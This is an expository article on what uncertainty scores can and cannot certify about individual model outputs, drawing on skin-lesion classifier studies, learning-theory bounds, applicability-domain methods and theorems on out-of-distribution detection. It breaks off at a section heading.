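# Training-data support and correct outputs: what uncertainty scores can and cannot certify

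## What does it mean for training data to support a decision, and why can the decision still be wrong?

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning where a program derives a rule from examples whose answers people already know. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph of a mole, with a label, such as "melanoma". A training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then produces outputs for inputs without labels. A model that outputs categories is called a classifier, and one that outputs quantities is called a regression model. A language model, which produces text piece by piece, also learns from examples, each pairing a stretch of text with what follows it.

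The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) sets out the usual formal framework. Inputs come from a source, which is a probability distribution that determines how often each kind of input appears. A true labelling rule gives the correct label for every input. The training procedure has access only to a finite list of inputs from the source and their labels, not to the distribution or the rule. A model's error is the probability that its output differs from the true label on a new input from the same source. Researchers call inputs from that source in-distribution and inputs from a different one out-of-distribution (OOD).

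Error in this sense is an average, but a user usually has a single case, where both correctness and data support matter. An output is correct if it matches the true answer for its input. Data support is how far the training data determine what the output for that input should be.

Nobody knows the true answer when a model is used, so developers compute an uncertainty score, a number meant to rise as an output deserves less trust. Many classifiers produce a probability for each possible answer, and a simple score is one minus the largest probability. For example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 for four diagnoses give a score of 0.30. If the score passes a set value, called a threshold, the system warns the user or abstains (declines to answer). In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) combined several such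 numbers into one score for skin lesions and fixed two thresholds using images they had set aside. The system gives an automatic suggestion for a lesion below the lower threshold, sends one between the two to a specialist for review, and defers on one above the upper threshold. Most models have no such arrangement. They return a prediction for every input, however little it resembles the training data, as Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI for Business*.

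### Four combinations of support and correctness

Skin-lesion classifiers illustrate the different combinations of support and correctness, because researchers have tested them on images from many clinics and on diseases absent from training. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2019 public contest. The organisers supplied 25,331 training images from Vienna and Barcelona, covering eight diagnoses, and tested 129 image-only algorithms from 64 teams on 8,238 further images, some of which showed conditions outside the eight. Image classifiers have changed since then, but few later tests separate these combinations so clearly.

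In the ordinary case, the training data supports an output and the output is correct. For example, nevi (common moles) made up over half of the training images, and the 25 best algorithms recognised pigmented nevi 83% of the time.

An output can also be supported by the data and still be wrong, for several unrelated reasons. The most common is that the input does not determine the answer. Suppose 100 lesions look identical to the camera, but 90 are nevi and 10 are melanomas. The data support "nevus" as the best output, but it is wrong for ten patients, and more photographs of the same kind would not correct those errors. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data there is, unlike epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. *MEL-IA* (2026), which describes a hospital system, attributes most of the system's errors to visually ambiguous lesions. A different kind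 of information may still help in such cases. In *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Henning (2026) gives the example of a factory camera positioned so that dust and a material defect look identical. A person can turn the part to see it from another angle.

Wrong labels have a different effect, because they make the training data support a wrong answer. In the skin contest, the labels for all malignant and biopsied lesions came from laboratory examination of tissue, but the labels for benign lesions that nobody had biopsied could rest on the unanimous opinion of at least three experts. Any mistake those experts shared would enter the training data as a label, and a model that repeated it would have many examples supporting its answer.

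Misleading features are harder to notice. On images from one source in the contest, the top 25 algorithms recognised 99.0% of nevi and no melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think the uneven mix of diagnoses across sources probably explains the gap. If nearly every training image with a certain look shows a nevus, an algorithm can learn to predict "nevus" from that look, even when the lesion is a melanoma. The zero rate suggests that the source had very few melanomas, so the figure is more useful as an illustration of this effect than as a measure of its size. A supported output also becomes wrong if the correct answer changes after training.

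Unsupported outputs are often right. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* describes a model for three conditions seen in emergency departments: urticaria, shingles and cellulitis. Its developers built it using 6,000 images from two centres and tested it on 100 images from a third hospital not involved in development. It classified 96 correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 99%. The third hospital's patients did not differ significantly from the others in age or sex, so the images may have been less unfamiliar than the change of hospital suggests. Verbeke and colleagues give a clearer example, in which a few points lie along what may be a sine wave, with a gap in the middle. If the truth is a sine wave, a model that happens to draw one through the gap will be right there, although the points do not establish that shape.

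Developers worry most about outputs that are both unsupported and wrong. In the contest, the top 25 algorithms gave a malignant diagnosis to 47.1% of the images from untrained categories, most of which showed scars and benign inflammation. They labelled 32.4% of the images as basal cell carcinoma, probably because both it and most of the untrained conditions are pink. The organisers had provided a ninth answer for "none of the trained categories", and some teams built methods to use it. Even so, the algorithms identified 6% of these images as outside the trained categories, compared with 26% for dermatologists.

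### Three senses of "enough data"

Saying that a model had enough data can mean that it had enough on average, enough near the input in question, or enough to rule out every other answer. Only the last meaning specifies what a particular output has to be.

Enough on average is the subject of a classical theorem, which Schapire and Xi (2008), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, state in the form used here. Let H be a finite collection of candidate rules, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and suppose that the true rule is one of them. Draw m training examples independently from the source and pick any rule in H that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, the error of that rule on fresh inputs from the same source is at most ε, provided that

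m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

To prove the formula, call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H| e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

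With 2^20 candidate rules (about a million), an allowed error ε of 0.05 and a failure probability δ of 0.01, 370 examples are enough, because (ln 2^20 + ln(1/δ))/ε = (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05 = 369.4. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples, while halving the allowed error doubles the number needed. The result is a simple certificate, meaning a statement about outputs proved to hold, always or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions.

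The restriction to a fixed collection of rules is essential. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that returns the recorded label for any input in the training set and the same default answer for every other input. This rule fits the training data perfectly, but in their example it is wrong half the time on new inputs.

Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only the average error. A rule that is wrong on every lesion of a kind making up 4% of cases, and right on all others, has an error of 4%, which is within the 5% allowance. Under the theorem's assumptions, such a rule could fit all 370 examples only if the sample contained no lesion of that kind. For a kind fixed in advance, the probability of this is 0.96^370, or about 3 in 10 million. But a kind that makes up 0.5% of cases is missing from the sample with probability 0.995^370, or about 16%, and if there are twenty such kinds,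 the sample will lack about three of them on average. The assumptions can also fail in practice, because real labels contain mistakes and the true rule may lie outside the collection. The best available rule then fits the training data imperfectly, and it can be wrong on every lesion of a kind making up 4% of cases even when the training set contains many examples of that kind.

Whether a model has enough training data near an input depends on the number of similar examples, which can be a small part of the total, as in the contest data. The numbers of training images per diagnosis below come from *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection*, a 2026 study that used the same images. The accuracies are the medians that Combalia and colleagues reported across all submissions.

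| Diagnosis | Training images | Median accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nevus | 12,875 | 84% |
| Melanoma | 4,522 | 65% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 3,323 | 78% |
| Benign keratosis | 2,624 | 48% |
| Actinic keratosis | 867 | 30% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 628 | 34% |
| Vascular lesion | 253 | 44% |
| Dermatofibroma | 239 | 42% |

Accuracy tends to rise with the number of training images, but only loosely. Actinic keratosis, a rough patch of sun-damaged skin, had more than three times as many training images as vascular lesions but lower accuracy. Some diagnoses are also harder to tell apart because they look more alike. The count per diagnosis is only a coarse measure of how near the training images are to a new case. Nevi had by far the most training images, but accuracy on them fell from 83% for pigmented lesions to 35% for the clinically unusual ones without pigment. Nearness depends on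 which differences between images matter, and the total number of images doesn't determine that.

Having enough data to exclude every other answer is a stricter requirement. Suppose the 370 examples eliminate all but three of the original million rules, so the true rule remains unknown. The data still settle the answer for a particular mole if all three rules label it benign, but not if one labels it malignant. Henning makes the same point about steering a car. Many hypotheses give the same steering when the car is on the road, where human drivers supplied the data, but differ when it is off the road, where the data cannot separate them.

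Work on linear optimisation makes this idea exact for a decision-maker who wants the lowest-cost option when some of the costs are unknown. *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (2025) characterises which datasets suffice to find the best decision, depending on what the decision-maker already knows about the costs and on the structure of the problem. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) calls a dataset "pointwise sufficient" for a single case if all the possible costs still compatible with the measurements lead to the same set of optimal decisions. For example, a traveller who knows that one route takes 10 to 20 minutes and the other 25 to 40 needs no measurement to choose the quicker one, though both travel times remain uncertain.

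Nearness and exclusion can each occur without the other. If the true relation is known to be an exact straight line, two accurate points determine its value a thousand units away, where there are no examples. If the relation could be any curve, even a thousand points do not determine its value between two neighbouring points. Exclusion is relative to a list of candidate relations, and it can prove an output correct only if the true relation is on that list.

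### What can change between training and use

The theorem above assumes that training and test inputs come from the same source. Three ways this assumption can fail are worth distinguishing because they affect the training examples differently.

A new-class input is one whose true class is not among the answers the model can give. Verbeke and colleagues give the example of a model trained on cats and dogs that is shown a picture of a camel and confidently answers one or the other. Adding a "none of the above" answer is difficult because the model would have to learn it from examples too, and developers rarely have data representing everything it could include, as Rudner and Toner (2024) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. In dermatology the gap is permanent because some diseases are too rare to supply training images, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*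 (2021) notes. New-class inputs can still be common. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 of them in the contest's test set, a quarter of the total. A model restricted to the eight trained diagnoses will get every one of these images wrong.

In an input shift, the mix or look of the inputs changes, but the rule linking input to answer stays the same. For example, a melanoma has the same diagnosis whether a doctor photographs it through a dermatoscope (a magnifying lens with its own light) or a patient photographs it with a phone. Shakir and colleagues trained their classifier on dermatoscope images and tested it on smartphone images. Its macro-F1, which averages over diagnoses and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74.27% to 54.92%.

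In *NeuroPlast*, another 2026 study, a classifier's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2% when it was moved from Vienna images to Barcelona images, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the drop, because the Barcelona images were also harder in the 2019 contest, where the training data included images from both cities. Even with the diagnoses absent from training left out, median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on each diagnosis) in that contest was 68% for Vienna and 49% for Barcelona. The *NeuroPlast* classifier had also missed more than half of the melanomas in the Vienna images, which were the familiar ones.

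A change in the mix of cases can raise the error rate by itself. If the rule that fails on 4% of cases is used at a specialist clinic where the kind of lesion it gets wrong makes up 40% of cases, its error rate rises to 40%, even though the individual images look no different from those at the first clinic.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Varshney, 2021) tests the detection of images from different protocols separately from the detection of unknown diseases. This separation is sensible because the two cases call for different responses. When a familiar disease appears in an unfamiliar kind of photograph, the correct diagnosis is still among those the model can choose.

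Rule shift means that the same inputs now have different right answers. Suppose a health service decides that lesions of a certain appearance, which its doctors used to leave alone, now require a biopsy. A model that sorts photographs into "biopsy" and "no biopsy" receives the same pictures as before, but some of its old answers are now wrong. An uncertainty score computed from the picture and the unchanged model is the same as it was before the decision, so it cannot reveal the change. Detecting the change requires new labels or news of the decision.

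### Measuring how well a score warns

Suppose a classifier labels ten images, eight correctly and two wrongly. The correct outputs have uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.70. The wrong ones have scores of 0.25 and 0.90. If the classifier never abstains, its error rate is 20%.

With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers seven of the ten images, so its answer rate (the share of inputs it answers) is 70%. One of the seven answers is wrong, so its selective error (the error rate among answered inputs) is 1/7, or about 14%. A threshold of 0.22 lowers the selective error to zero and the answer rate to 40%. A low selective error is therefore hard to interpret without the answer rate, since a system can look accurate by answering only the easiest cases.

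A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of another. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the two wrong outputs and eight correct ones form 16 pairs. The wrong output at 0.25 scores higher than four correct ones, and the wrong output at 0.90 scores higher than all eight. That makes 12 pairs out of 16, so the AUROC is 0.75.

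The AUROC depends on which two groups are being compared. Suppose that the images with scores of 0.60 and 0.90 came from an unfamiliar clinic and the other eight from the clinic that supplied the training data. If we pair each unfamiliar image with each familiar one, the unfamiliar image has the higher score in 15 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.94. Yet even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the wrong label at 0.25, because that image is familiar, and would flag the image at 0.60, whose label is correct.

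Detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult. Shakir and colleagues tested whether their classifier's scores could separate 362 images of diagnoses outside its four classes from its ordinary test images, and the scores did so only to a limited degree.

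## How can one measure whether the training data cover a particular input?

Shakir and colleagues took their scores from a trained classifier, but one can also compare a new input directly with the training inputs. Developers can compute this kind of score before training a model, and it doesn't depend on which model they choose. Four common scores are leverage, the distance to the nearest training examples, estimated density, and the variance of a Gaussian process. Each rests on different assumptions about how inputs relate to answers.

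### Leverage, distance and density

Leverage comes from linear regression, which fits a straight line, or a flat surface if there are several input variables, to the training examples. Write each input as a column x of p numbers, the first of which is always 1, and stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X. The leverage of a new input is

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

If the true relation is linear and the training labels contain independent errors with variance σ², the fitted value at x has variance σ²h(x). Leverage therefore measures how far random errors in the labels can move the prediction at x. With one input variable the formula becomes

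h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average training input. For training inputs at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the leverage is 0.2 at x = 2, 0.6 at x = 4 and 6.6 at x = 10.

Leverage grows with distance from the average input and does not reflect gaps between training inputs. If the training inputs are 0, 1, 9 and 10, leverage is lowest at x = 5, which is four units from the nearest example. That low value is appropriate if the relation is a straight line but misleading if it can bend between 1 and 9.

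The distance from x to its k-th nearest training input is larger where the data have gaps, but we need a comparison to tell whether a given distance is large. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024), in *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, compute the same distance for every training example and find the share of examples whose distance is no larger than that of x. In their worked example with ten training points, the second-nearest neighbour of a new point is 0.286 away, and nine of the ten training points have a smaller distance. The user also supplies a guess at the share of outliers in the data, here 20% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The probability that the new point is an outlier is then Φ((0.9 − 0.8)/0.1) = Φ(1) = 0.84, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. A guess of 10% outliers would have lowered this probability to Φ(0) =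 0.5.

Density measures how common inputs like x are. A simple estimate places a small bump K, such as a bell curve, on each training input and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ).

One can use the score −log p̂(x), where p̂ is the estimated density of the training inputs. The score is high where those inputs are sparse. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) describe the usual threshold, which classifies a fixed share of inputs from the training source, such as 95%, as familiar. At 95%, the system warns on about 5% of ordinary inputs.

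Adding training data affects density and distance differently. Suppose a kind of lesion makes up 0.5% of cases. A training set of 200 images contains about one example, and a set of 100,000 contains about 500. As the set grows, the distance from a new lesion of this kind to its nearest training example shrinks, but the density at that lesion stays about the same because the kind still makes up 0.5% of cases. A density score can therefore mark a rare kind of input as poorly covered even when the training set contains many examples of it.

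### Reversing a label in a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a mean and a variance for each input. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the true values at two inputs go together. The squared-exponential kernel with variance 1 and length 1 is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), so nearby inputs have similar values and distant ones are nearly unrelated. Let K hold the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k the values between x and each training input, y the training labels, s² the noise variance of the labels, and I the identity matrix. The mean and variance at x are

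m(x) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k.

The labels y appear in the mean but not in the variance.

With a single training point at x = 0 and a noise variance of 0.01, the formulas reduce to m(x) = y·exp(−x²/2)/1.01 and v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²)/1.01. The table gives their values for the label y = +1 and the reversed label y = −1.

| Input x | Variance | Mean, label +1 | Mean, label −1 |
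|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | −0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.874 | −0.874 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.601 | −0.601 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.011 | −0.011 |

The variance is about 0.01 at the training point and close to its maximum of 1 three units away. Reversing the label changes the sign of every prediction but doesn't change the variances. Suppose the true value at x = 0 is +1 but someone recorded −1. The model predicts −0.99 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the true value is about 20 standard deviations from the prediction. The variance can't be used to detect the mistake because it is calculated without the labels, as are leverage, distance and density.

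Contradictory labels can lower the variance. Suppose the training set has one example at x = 0, labelled +1. Adding a second example there, labelled −1, moves the mean at that point to 0 and lowers the variance from 0.0099 to 0.0050, because the second example counts as further evidence about the same value. Labels that far apart are almost impossible if the noise variance really is 0.01, but the formula uses that figure whatever the labels are.

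An exception arises when the user fits the kernel settings to the labels, as is common. The usual method picks the settings under which the observed labels are most probable, and it does so by maximising

−½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + s²I),

leaving out a constant. Take two training inputs, at 0 and 1, and let the method choose between a length of 1 and a length of 0.25. If both labels are +1, the expression is −0.40 for the longer length and −1.00 for the shorter, so the method picks the longer one. If the labels are +1 and −1, the values are −2.26 and −1.00, and the method picks the shorter one, since the answer seems to change quickly. The variance halfway between the two inputs is 0.04 in the first case and 0.96 in the second.

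So labels can affect the variance indirectly, by changing how far each example's influence reaches. But one still cannot use the variance to check the labels, because reversing both labels at once leaves the expression, the chosen length and the variance unchanged.

### Measures that also use the neighbours' labels

Shahbazi and Asudeh add the labels directly. They argue that a prediction is unreliable if the training set has too few similar examples or if the similar examples disagree. The outlier probability described above, which they write P_o, covers the lack of examples. For a question with two possible answers, they measure disagreement by the entropy of the labels among the k nearest neighbours:

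P_u = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of neighbours with one of the two labels. P_u is 0 if all the neighbours agree and 1 if they split evenly. In regression, they use the spread of the neighbours' values around their average, and rank it against the spread around the training examples.

They combine the two numbers into a strong warning, P_o × P_u, which is high only if both problems are present, and a weak warning, P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u, which is high if either one is. For the new point with P_o = 0.84, the strong warning is 0 and the weak warning is 0.84 if its two neighbours have the same label. If they have different labels, the strong warning is 0.84 and the weak warning is 1.

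The disagreement term detects some errors that the input-only scores miss. It also picks up aleatoric uncertainty, as with the nevi and melanomas that look identical to the camera. If ten neighbours all have the same label and someone reverses one of them, P_u rises from 0 to 0.47. But if someone reverses all ten, the neighbours agree again and P_u returns to 0. Experts who consistently mislabel one kind of lesion produce the same pattern.

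A high score also does not mean that the output is wrong. In an illustration by Shahbazi and Asudeh, a classifier labels two points far from the training data, one correctly and one incorrectly.

### Applicability domains in chemistry and mapping

Chemists routinely use input-only scores. They build models that predict a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from numbers calculated from its structure, called descriptors. In 2004 the OECD's member countries agreed on principles for validating such models for regulatory use, one of which is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability". This domain is the set of molecules for which the developer considers the model's predictions reliable.

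A simple method is to exclude any molecule with a descriptor outside its range in the training set. Many developers instead use leverage, with a warning limit of 3p/n, which is three times the average leverage of the training examples. A model with four descriptors and a constant term has p = 5, so with n = 100 training molecules the limit is 0.15. Developers often plot leverage against the model's error on each training molecule to distinguish unusual molecules from badly predicted ones, which may be different molecules.

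Environmental scientists face a similar problem when they measure something such as soil carbon at a limited number of sites and predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. Meyer and Pebesma proposed a method for this in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2021). For each location on the map, they find the distance to the nearest training site in the space of predictor variables, giving more weight to variables that matter more to the model. They divide this by the average distance between training sites to get a dissimilarity index. They then set a threshold using cross-validation, which involves repeatedly setting aside part of the training data and testing the model on it. The threshold is the largest index among the set-aside sites, excluding outliers. Locations below it form the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should be a fair guide to the model's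 average error. The weights come from a model fitted to labels, so labels affect the index indirectly, as they do when a user fits a kernel.

In one experiment, Shahbazi and Asudeh tested how well scores of this kind track error when predicting altitude from latitude and longitude. They used a data set of 434,874 road records from North Jutland in Denmark. They drew 30 training sets of 10,000 records each and tested predictions at 6,400 points spread uniformly over the region, with true altitudes from a public elevation service. They then grouped the test points by score and compared each group's score with its mean squared error. The correlation was 0.73 for the strong warning and 0.78 for the weak one.

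These figures describe groups of predictions, and averaging within a group removes most of the scatter between individual cases. Even with a correlation of 0.78 between groups, many predictions with high scores can be accurate and some with low scores can be bad. For predicting house prices the correlations were 0.91 and 0.70, but the test was more favourable to the measures. No service supplies the true price of an arbitrary house, so Shahbazi and Asudeh moved outliers from the training data to the test set, which creates the sparse regions that the score detects. They report consistent results when they left the outliers in the training data.

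### Distance and density depend on the representation

The distance between two inputs depends on how they are represented as numbers. Suppose a training set records each patient's age in years and lesion width in millimetres, and has two cases: a 50-year-old with a 6 mm lesion and a 60-year-old with a 20 mm lesion. A new patient is 52 and has an 18 mm lesion. The distances to the two cases are 12.2 and 8.2, so the 60-year-old is nearer. Centimetres are an equally valid unit for the width, but with them the distances become 2.3 and 8.0, so the 50-year-old is nearer.

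Rescaling each variable to a common range removes the dependence on units, but it is still a choice about how to weight the variables, since it gives each one equal weight whether or not it affects the answer. This choice matters more for photographs, because moving a picture a few pixels to the left changes almost every pixel value but not the diagnosis. Developers therefore often measure distances between features that a trained network computes, instead of between pixels.

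Densities have the same weakness. Le Lan and Dinh point out that stretching part of the scale used to measure inputs lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density. For example, suppose a factory makes cubes with edge lengths x between 0 and 1, with density 2x, so large cubes are more common than small ones. An inspector could equally well record the area of a face, x², or the volume, x³.

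| Quantity recorded | Density at the small cube (edge 0.1) | Density at the large cube (edge 0.9) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Edge length | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Face area | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Volume | 6.7 | 0.74 |

The cubes are the same in every row, and each quantity can be calculated exactly from the others. Yet the small cube looks unusual when measured by edge length, ordinary by area, and more typical than the large cube by volume.

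Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for continuous inputs from a convex region (one with no dents or holes) where the density is positive everywhere, a suitable invertible change of coordinates can give each point almost any density. With two or more variables, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. These results hold even when the density is known perfectly, so better estimation would not help. Nobody would choose such coordinates by accident, and density can still be useful in practice. But using a density score always assumes that the chosen coordinates are suitable, and developers rarely state this assumption.

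### When density models rated unfamiliar images as more likely

In the late 2010s, researchers found that density scores could fail as a measure of whether the training data cover an input. They had begun to train deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn to produce new examples resembling the training data. Many of these models also return a likelihood for any input, meaning its probability or density under the model, so a low likelihood seemed to be a reasonable warning that the training data did not cover the input.

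Nalisnick and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) summarizes the results. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers (SVHN) than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST). On such pairs, likelihood was worse than guessing at telling the two datasets apart.

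*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports how well the plain likelihood and three later repairs distinguish clothing from unfamiliar images. The table shows the AUROC for each. One repair divides the likelihood by that of a second model, another corrects it for the complexity of the image, and the third, which the paper proposes, changes how the model handles fine detail.

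| Unfamiliar images | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction | Frequency method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 | 0.887 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

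An AUROC of 0.165 means that a digit scored as more familiar than a piece of clothing in about five out of six pairs. The plain likelihood was nearly perfect on three of the other sets, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. The likelihood ratio and the complexity correction both fixed the result on digits, but each scored close to chance on another set. Another method in the same comparison scored at least 0.96 on all eight of the paper's unfamiliar sets.

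Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) offer one of the competing explanations in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They found that normalizing flows, which are generative models made of invertible steps, learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and other general properties of images that unfamiliar images can also have.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that when data have many variables, the region of highest density may contain almost none of the data. In a standard bell-shaped distribution over 1,000 variables, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √1000 ≈ 32 units away from it. An unfamiliar image near such a centre could therefore have a high likelihood even though training images almost never occur there. On this view, a detector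 should check whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and an unusually high value is as suspicious as a low one.

Zhang and colleagues reject this account for the image collections above because it requires that the source of the clothing pictures could produce handwritten digits, however rarely. They find it more plausible that it never would. In that case, a perfect model would give digits a likelihood of zero and detect every one, so the high likelihoods must come from estimation errors. They show that small errors are enough to cause the failure.

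This seems to contradict Le Lan and Dinh's claim that even a perfect density model can fail, but the two papers make different assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, while Zhang and colleagues argue that it is zero at the unfamiliar images, and a density of zero stays zero under any change of coordinates. Under either assumption, a finite training set cannot show whether an input is impossible under the distribution the set was drawn from or merely rare. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (2025) still lists high likelihoods for unseen data among the known weaknesses of deep generative models.

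### Why no detector works against every unfamiliar source

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score can work against every possible unfamiliar source, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar one. Their theorem covers detectors that reduce one input at a time to a single number and compare it with a threshold. It assumes that different inputs can share the same score, which is nearly always true for pictures.

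For example, suppose a familiar source produces images A and B with probability 0.4 each, and C and D with probability 0.1 each. Each image's score is the negative log of its probability under this source, so A and B share one score, and C and D share a higher one. Suppose an unfamiliar source produces A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. Both sources then produce the lower score 80% of the time and the higher score 20% of the time, so any threshold flags the same share of inputs from each, and the AUROC is 0.5. A different score could separate these two sources, but it would fail to separate some other pair.

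The unfamiliar source in this example produces only images that the familiar source also produces, so no single image can prove that it came from the unfamiliar source. A batch of 20 images with neither B nor D would be strong evidence, because the chance of getting such a batch from the familiar source is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study what a detector can learn from training data that contain no unfamiliar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* extends their 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some training procedure gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the data grow, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources considered.

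If those pairs include all possible sources, detection is not learnable for any useful collection of detectors. The proof uses a necessary condition. Let R_in be a detector's error on familiar inputs, R_out its error on unfamiliar ones, and α the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. For every α, the detectors available must satisfy

min [(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

where "min" stands for the lowest value that any detector in the collection can approach. In other words, being good at one task must not cost anything at the other. The condition fails when both sources produce some of the same inputs. If unfamiliar inputs are rare, the best detector accepts the shared inputs, and if they are common, it flags them. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they carry no information about which situation applies.

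Fang and colleagues then suppose that the two sources never produce the same input. Detection is still not learnable if the collection of detectors has a finite VC dimension, each input has at least one detector that flags it, and there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector may accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can sort into "familiar" and "unfamiliar" in every possible way. The condition that it be finite is surprising, because a finite VC dimension is what makes ordinary supervised learning possible. Similar results hold when AUROC is the measure of success.

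Detection becomes learnable in this setting if the number of possible inputs is finite and the collection of detectors is rich enough. A procedure can then accept exactly the inputs that appeared in training and flag the rest, and with enough data the training set will include nearly everything the familiar source produces. This is little help for digital images because, although their number is finite, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations and not expect a universal one.

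In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) report some results that are more pessimistic than those in the 2022 paper and some that are less so. They disprove that paper's conjecture that a finite VC dimension suffices when some detector in the collection is perfect. They also show that separating the sources is not enough, whatever detectors are available. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no procedure can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for all pairs of separate sources. With α = 0.1, this limit is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

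Garov and Chaudhuri get their more hopeful results by relaxing the definition. Fang and colleagues require a single sample size that works for all the pairs of sources, whereas Garov and Chaudhuri also consider procedures that keep drawing examples until they have enough. The number needed depends on the familiar source and has no fixed limit. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's main results, which all assume that the two sources never produce the same input.

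| Further assumption | Can a procedure learn to detect? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Sources lie more than a known distance apart | Yes | If familiar inputs fill a region of known size |
| One source has a density of known smoothness | Yes | If familiar inputs fill a region of known size |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not with two or more variables | No |
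| Convex region, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

Suppose we know that every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every input the familiar source can produce. A detector can then use the nearest-neighbour score, accepting an input if it is within τ of some training example and flagging it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because the training examples all come from the familiar source. Its only mistakes are false alarms on familiar inputs that have no training example within τ, and these become rarer as the training data grow.

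The number of examples needed can be very large. If the region of familiar inputs is divided into N cells, each at most τ across, one training example in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell. With n examples, the expected share of familiar inputs in empty cells is at most N/(2.718n). If the inputs lie on a line 10 units long and τ is 1, there are 10 cells, and 100 examples bring the expected false alarm rate below 4%. If they fill a cube 10 units wide in ten dimensions and τ is still 1, covering it takes about 10¹⁵ cells. Real images may occupy only a small part of the space their pixels allow, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that favourable properties of real data may explain why practical detectors work as well as they do. τ still has to be chosen using outside knowledge, because the training set contains no unfamiliar inputs from which to estimate it.

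## What do scores read from a trained classifier measure?

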